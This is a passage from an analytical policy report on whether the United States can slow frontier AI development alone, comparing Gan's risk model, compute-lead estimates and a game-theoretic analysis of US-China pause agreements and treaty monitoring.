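A government deciding whether to slow its AI companies has to guess what other governments will do. Few models give the second country its own path. Gan's model is the most detailed of these, and it estimates the risk of catastrophe as well as dates.

### How Gan calculates risk

Earlier sections used Gan's equations for how a follower catches up. He adds a monthly chance that AI causes a catastrophe, by which he means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI:

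$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

$F$ is AI capability, which runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having AI that capable in use. The term $k(F)\,\dot{F}$ is the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress, $\dot{F}$. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A steady risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

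Slowing down therefore exposes people to each level of AI for more months, but they reach each level knowing more about safety.

At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety, and takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale. With no rival, its chance of causing a catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. Three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the scale, which the leader crosses in the last three months. The follower starts six months behind and gains safety knowledge half as fast.

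The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them only as an example and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The project also guessed that strict limits on risk could lower the 75 percent to about 40 while America stayed ahead of China. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would produce that 40 percent and calculates how effective safety research must be for this to happen. By his calculation, a year of safety research at the normal level removes 64 percent of the danger at every later stage. Much of the benefit he finds in pausing depends on this assumption.

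### Pausing alone and pausing together

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff. In the last column, the danger continues until both countries have completed theirs.

| What the countries do | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger ends when both have arrived |
|---|---|---|
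| Both race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and gives its customers the spare compute | 71 percent | 96 percent |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and puts the spare compute into safety | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7 percent | 79 percent |

If both countries pause for 12 months instead of 24, the risk in the middle column is 27 percent, barely lower than the 29 percent the leader achieves alone. An agreement helps mainly because it allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months, but two countries that pause together can wait for as long as the agreement holds. A joint pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3 percent.

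What the leader does with its chips matters much more. A pause with safety research cuts the world's risk by 51 points, while an equally long pause without it cuts the risk by 9. In the first pause, the leader uses 55 percent of its compute for safety, and by Gan's equations a year at that level removes almost 90 percent of the later danger. A model that measures only months of delay would score both pauses the same.

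These results depend a good deal on the inputs. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a risk of 49 percent instead of 29. If the leader's own risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a race between the two countries carries a risk of 28 percent, so there is far less risk for a pause to prevent.

#### Does the first arrival end the danger?

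The middle column is right only if the winner can stop the loser's AI from causing a catastrophe. Gan suggests that it might do so through a defensive intervention, but he assumes this rather than deriving it. This would be hard for a country whose lead may be a few months, because it would have to find every dangerous AI project abroad and either shut it down or defend everyone against it.

Without that assumption, the follower still has to go through the most dangerous stage itself, and a unilateral pause lowers the world's risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Making the follower safer helps more. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the same pause would leave a risk of 62 percent. If it kept its own slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent.

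This is one reason to make companies publish their safety research. Publication gives followers free capability research, as the section on diffusion explained, but in Gan's model it could also reduce the world's risk more than the pause itself does.

### Rules that lower the leader's risk and raise the world's

Gan also tests rules that last for the whole takeoff. The next table covers the case where the follower keeps racing and the first arrival ends the danger. It separates catastrophes by which country's AI causes them. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

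| Rule for the leader | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67 percent | 13 percent | 80 percent |
| Safety gets 25 percent of compute, taken from customers | 41 percent | 16 percent | 57 percent |
| Research gets 5 percent and safety 25 percent | 11 percent | 31 percent | 41 percent |
| Research gets 0.85 percent and safety 25 percent | 4 percent | 64 percent | 67 percent |
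| Research must use older models | 51 percent | 36 percent | 87 percent |
| Monthly limit on risk | 49 percent | 47 percent | 97 percent |

With no rival, the last two rules would lower the leader's risk from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent. With a rival, they raise the world's risk because they slow the leader most when AI is most dangerous. The leader takes longer to cross the upper half of the scale than the three months it would otherwise need, and the follower arrives there with less safety knowledge and no rule of its own. Under the monthly limit, at one point the follower is only a month and a half from catching a leader that stopped.

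Fixing the share of compute used for research spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, so the two countries spend less time at the top of it together. But the strictest share, 0.85 percent, does worse than the moderate one, 5 percent. By Gan's equations, the stricter share lengthens takeoff from 33 months to 47. The risk from the follower's AI then rises from 31 to 64 percent, while the risk from the leader's AI falls only from 11 to 4 percent.

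That ranking reverses if the first arrival doesn't end the danger. The risk is then 67 percent with the 0.85 percent share and 86 percent with the 5 percent share. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower also moves more slowly and has more time to learn about safety before it reaches the dangerous stage. Nobody knows whether the first arrival would end the danger, and a government would need to know that to choose how strict a cap should be.

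The rule that gives safety a quarter of all compute cuts the world's risk from 80 to 57 percent without reducing the leader's lead. It takes the compute from customers, so it doesn't delay new capabilities.

The AI Futures Project makes the opposite argument about timing. It says that a constant cap on research compute adds most of its time at low capability, where extra time is least valuable. An extra month late in takeoff is more valuable, because moving too fast is riskier then and smarter AI can help with safety research. This is right for a leader with no close rival. But the project adds that more time at low capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. Gan's follower gets most of its progress that way, so his result roughly quantifies this exception. How much a country should slow down late in takeoff therefore depends on how well its companies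 protect their models.

### The AI Futures Project's policy explorer

The AI Futures Project has a policy explorer on its AI Futures Model website. Lifland links to it in his estimate of the effect of a 60- to 90-day waiting period. The settings saved in the link list a "Leading lab", marked as American, and, as a separate entry, what appears to be a Chinese developer.

A list of developers doesn't show what passes between them or whether a user can apply a rule to only one of them.

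Lifland expects the waiting period to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If the Chinese developer in the explorer advances independently, it still reaches that point on the same date, and the delay would use up all or nearly all of a four-month American lead, or roughly half of an eight-month one. If the Chinese developer learns from the American one, its date slips too and America keeps more of its lead. A user can check which case applies by slowing only the American developer, if the explorer allows that, and seeing whether the Chinese curve moves.

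### Can the United States afford to slow down alone?

#### What nine times as much compute buys

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has room to pace its frontier AI development because its main advantage over China is in compute, where it leads by several years, compared with only a few months in research.

America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but several companies share it. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so he calculates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable AI. That implies a research elasticity of about 0.5, the value used throughout the earlier examples.

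An American lab could therefore spend a much smaller share of its compute on research and still progress as fast as a Chinese one. Suppose both spend 64 percent, as Larsen and Dean's example company does. The American lab could go down to about 18 percent before its research became slower than the Chinese lab's. At the proposed cap of 15 percent, its research would be about 9 percent slower, a small enough difference that a lab that started out ahead could stay ahead for quite a while.

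The earlier section on diffusion put the lowest safe share at 5.6 percent by comparing all of America's compute with all of China's. That comparison is fair only if American companies pool what they learn. Competing labs repeat much of each other's work, so the stricter figure of 18 percent is the better guide for now.

Parrack adds a second use for the compute. If American and Chinese AI stayed about equally good, America could still run nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else, or 15 times as much if three American labs each matched it. This is a strong argument if the two countries' AI really is about equally good. It is weaker late in a fast takeoff, when a few months could separate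 two very different generations of AI and having more AI workers might matter little.

He also suggests that pacing might not slow America much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. The time saved could plausibly make up for a short waiting period, but not for a cap that delays takeoff by a year.

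His point about security is harder to dismiss. America's lead is worth little if China can steal it overnight, and American labs aren't on track to protect their models against a state. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave America further ahead when AI becomes superhuman.

#### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack raises three objections to his own case. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. In the AI Futures Project's scenario described earlier, pooling leaves the largest American project with 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's, instead of 3.5 times, so its research at equal capability is only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Under the 15 percent cap, the American project's research would run at 59 to 68 percent of the Chinese project's speed. To stay level, America would need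 a cap of 32 to 43 percent. Of the three objections, this one would weaken his case most in the short term, because China could pool its chips without making or buying new ones.

Export controls might also fail. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections from a think tank, the Institute for Progress, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, 10 times as much with the usual amount of smuggling, and 1.7 times as much if Washington allowed direct sales of good chips to China.

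Installed compute grows so fast that a change in chip sales soon changes each country's total. Suppose the two countries' combined stock grows 2.5-fold a year and America gets about 63% of new chips. Its advantage in compute falls from 9-fold to 2.8-fold after one year and to about 2-fold after two. If the leading labs keep the same shares of their countries' compute, the American lab's 3.5-fold advantage almost disappears after the first year.

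Whether this will happen is an open question in Washington. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group writes that the US could bargain over the controls with China or enforce them much more strictly, but that a middle path is more likely. Chinese chip production is a slower threat. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its sanctions as poorly as it does now, and that robust enforcement could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. A one-year slowdown that starts soon would be over by then, but a slowdown of many years would still be under way.

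Parrack's remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project replies that America can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Washington would have to notice in time, and estimates of America's lead after Kimi K3 ranged from weeks to about six months.

A leader that loses its lead early might still finish takeoff first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops advancing for 36 months while the follower secretly advances and overtakes it. The leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody left to copy and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. With Parrack's numbers, a Chinese lab would run at about 53 percent of the American pace, so the leader would have much less time to recover. An accident in the last three months of takeoff, when AI covers half of the capability scale,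 might leave the leader no time to recover.

#### What safety laws cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the cost of safety laws, which he finds is very low.

Alexander starts with two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he puts at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 would cost perhaps $25 to $75 billion, so testing adds a thousandth at most. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1 percent of training costs. He adds maybe another 1 percent for the next round of laws, which he expects to require outside audits and ways of locating chips. If America could train a model 10 times as large as China's best before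 these laws, it could train one about 9.8 times as large after them.

With an elasticity of 0.5, losing 2 percent of research compute would delay a year's work by about four days. That delay is negligible compared with the benefit of export controls, and Alexander points out that some people who warn about safety laws also support selling chips to China.

His estimate covers laws such as California's that make companies disclose their plans and test for dangerous abilities. It doesn't apply to pacing, because a 15 percent cap on research deliberately takes away more than three quarters of a company's research compute.

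Even for testing laws, a percentage of training costs may be the wrong measure of the burden. If a company can't use a new model for its own research until a two-week test is over, the test works like a 14-day waiting period, however little the testers charge. By Lifland's estimates, such a wait, kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. That is still a short delay, but it is several times the four days estimated from the cost alone.

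Alexander also isn't sure that safety laws slow America relative to China at all. California's law makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

#### Affordable and too short

The AI Futures Project agrees that America has room to slow down, but estimates that domestic rules can gain a year or so at most, while international agreements could gain years and potentially decades. Larsen and Dean say the year gained from their cap most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

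Parrack and Lifland could both be right, since a slowdown can preserve America's lead and still be too short. In practice, they differ over how much a year of safety research achieves. Gan's equations rest on optimistic assumptions about this, but the longest safe unilateral pause still leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, America could keep its lead throughout the pause and end it with most of the danger remaining.

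### How the other government might respond

All of these estimates need an assumption about what Beijing does while America slows down. It could race, slow down as well, or negotiate.

Gan models the choice as a game in which each of two governments either pauses or races. If there is no catastrophe, each country gets 1 for surviving. Control of the future is worth another 4, which goes entirely to a country that races alone and is otherwise split evenly. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each has an expected payoff of $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5$.

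| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 2.5 each | America 0.6, China 3.2 |
| **America races** | America 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In this game, America and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If America pauses alone, China races, which leaves America worse off than if it had never paused.

The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and thinks China might follow America's example because China also wants AI development to be safe. In Gan's game, if China believed that racing alone carried a risk of more than 34 percent, instead of 20, racing would be worth less than 2.5 to it and it would choose to pause too. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore lead China to pause, just as a treaty could. But Gan made up all the values, as he says himself, so the 34 percent is evidence only that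 China's choice can change within a plausible range of values.

#### An agreement that both can check

When trust isn't enough, the countries can pay for monitoring. In the game, a country that races in secret gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if the other side does and restarts its own programme. Racing in secret stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 percent:

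$$0.68 \times 3.2 + 0.32 \times 1.0 \approx 2.5$$

To prevent cheating, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding it while the other country still has time to react. If findings arrive at a rate of $m$ per month and the other country has $w$ months to react, the chance of a timely finding is $1 - e^{-mw}$. Reaching 32 percent requires $m$ to be at least $0.383/w$, so halving the time doubles the monitoring needed. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, but monitoring reduces that gain by $27m$, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. The two limits meet when $w$ is 6.9 months. With less time, the loss from the monitoring needed to prevent cheating exceeds the gain from the agreement.

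America's time to react is the time China would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause even if everyone obeys. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret project that starts later can use more of them. The time to react falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worth enforcing.

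Gan's estimate of how long the agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also promise to do equal safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. If China gets only about half of its progress from diffusion, the low end of the previous estimate, the agreement can last roughly five months, because a country that does more of its own research catches up faster.

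A very high danger makes cheating harder to deter, because a country's threat to race again if it catches the other cheating is credible only if it is willing to do so. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from his main scenario, the leader would rather stay paused and lose than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters China. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

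The game also leaves out the information that inspections reveal, since Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. He cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough to verify an AI pause may also learn how to build the model.

#### A deal that keeps China in second place

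A joint pause freezes the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently second, so America must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

Gan's game gives some support to the first half of this. If America expects 55 percent of the control instead of 50, both in a race and under the agreement, China gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The agreement then fails after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. At 60 percent, it fails after 2.9 months.

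In the game, such a threat works if it makes an open race worse for China. Suppose throttling lowers China's payoff by 0.3 whenever it refuses the deal or inspectors catch it cheating. Its payoff from a race then falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the time America needs to react falls from 6.9 to 5.9 months, and the agreement lasts until about month 23. This extension is useful, but the threat can't stop the time America has to react from shrinking. The calculation also leaves out the harm to America from carrying out the threat, which affects whether China would believe it.

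#### Which models include a response

In the simulations that produce the 80, 29 and 27 percent figures, China's research follows a fixed path, so China doesn't respond. China chooses only in the agreement game, where it decides once whether to pause or race, with payoffs that Gan picked himself. The game uses China's catch-up time from the simulations, but nothing in it changes how hard China works on research after America slows down.

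Parrack's comparison of research speeds doesn't model any choices either, though his objection about pooled compute concerns a Chinese response. The AI Futures Project proposes that America tighten its limit on risk if China adopts similar rules and loosen it if China speeds up. Nobody has yet simulated two governments that keep adjusting to each other like this throughout a takeoff. Real governments would also have to act without knowing how capable the other side's AI is. Gan's game leaves out this uncertainty, but he points to a separate model by Emery-Xu and colleagues that deals with it.

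### Money and people that never move

Neither Gan's model nor Parrack's calculation allows investment, chips or researchers to move between countries. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries regardless of the law, and lists this as a limitation of the model because a slowdown could change how much people invest.

Some of the missing effects are easy to add by hand. The smallest research share that keeps America ahead rises in proportion to the follower's research compute. In an earlier example, a strict American law with 15 percent leakage raised research compute abroad by 29 percent. If China's research compute rose by as much, the smallest safe share would rise from 0.86 to 1.1 percent with Gan's weak follower, or from 5.6 to 7.2 percent with the stronger one. A leading American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 to 2.7 times, which would still let it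 do research about 1.65 times as fast. On these numbers, leakage means America would need a somewhat larger research share to stay ahead, but it could still slow down.

Emigrating researchers could matter even more. In the simple version of the catch-up equation, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the researchers bring knowledge worth two months of the follower's progress, the follower needs fewer than 10 months. A dozen well-chosen people might bring that much, and they could arrive long before a new data centre opened.

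The harder problem is that a model of America and China leaves out the places where most of the compute and researchers that leave America would probably go, such as the Gulf states or Britain. To track the money and people that a law drives out, a model would need at least a third country that can buy American chips, hire American researchers and decide whether to pass the same law.
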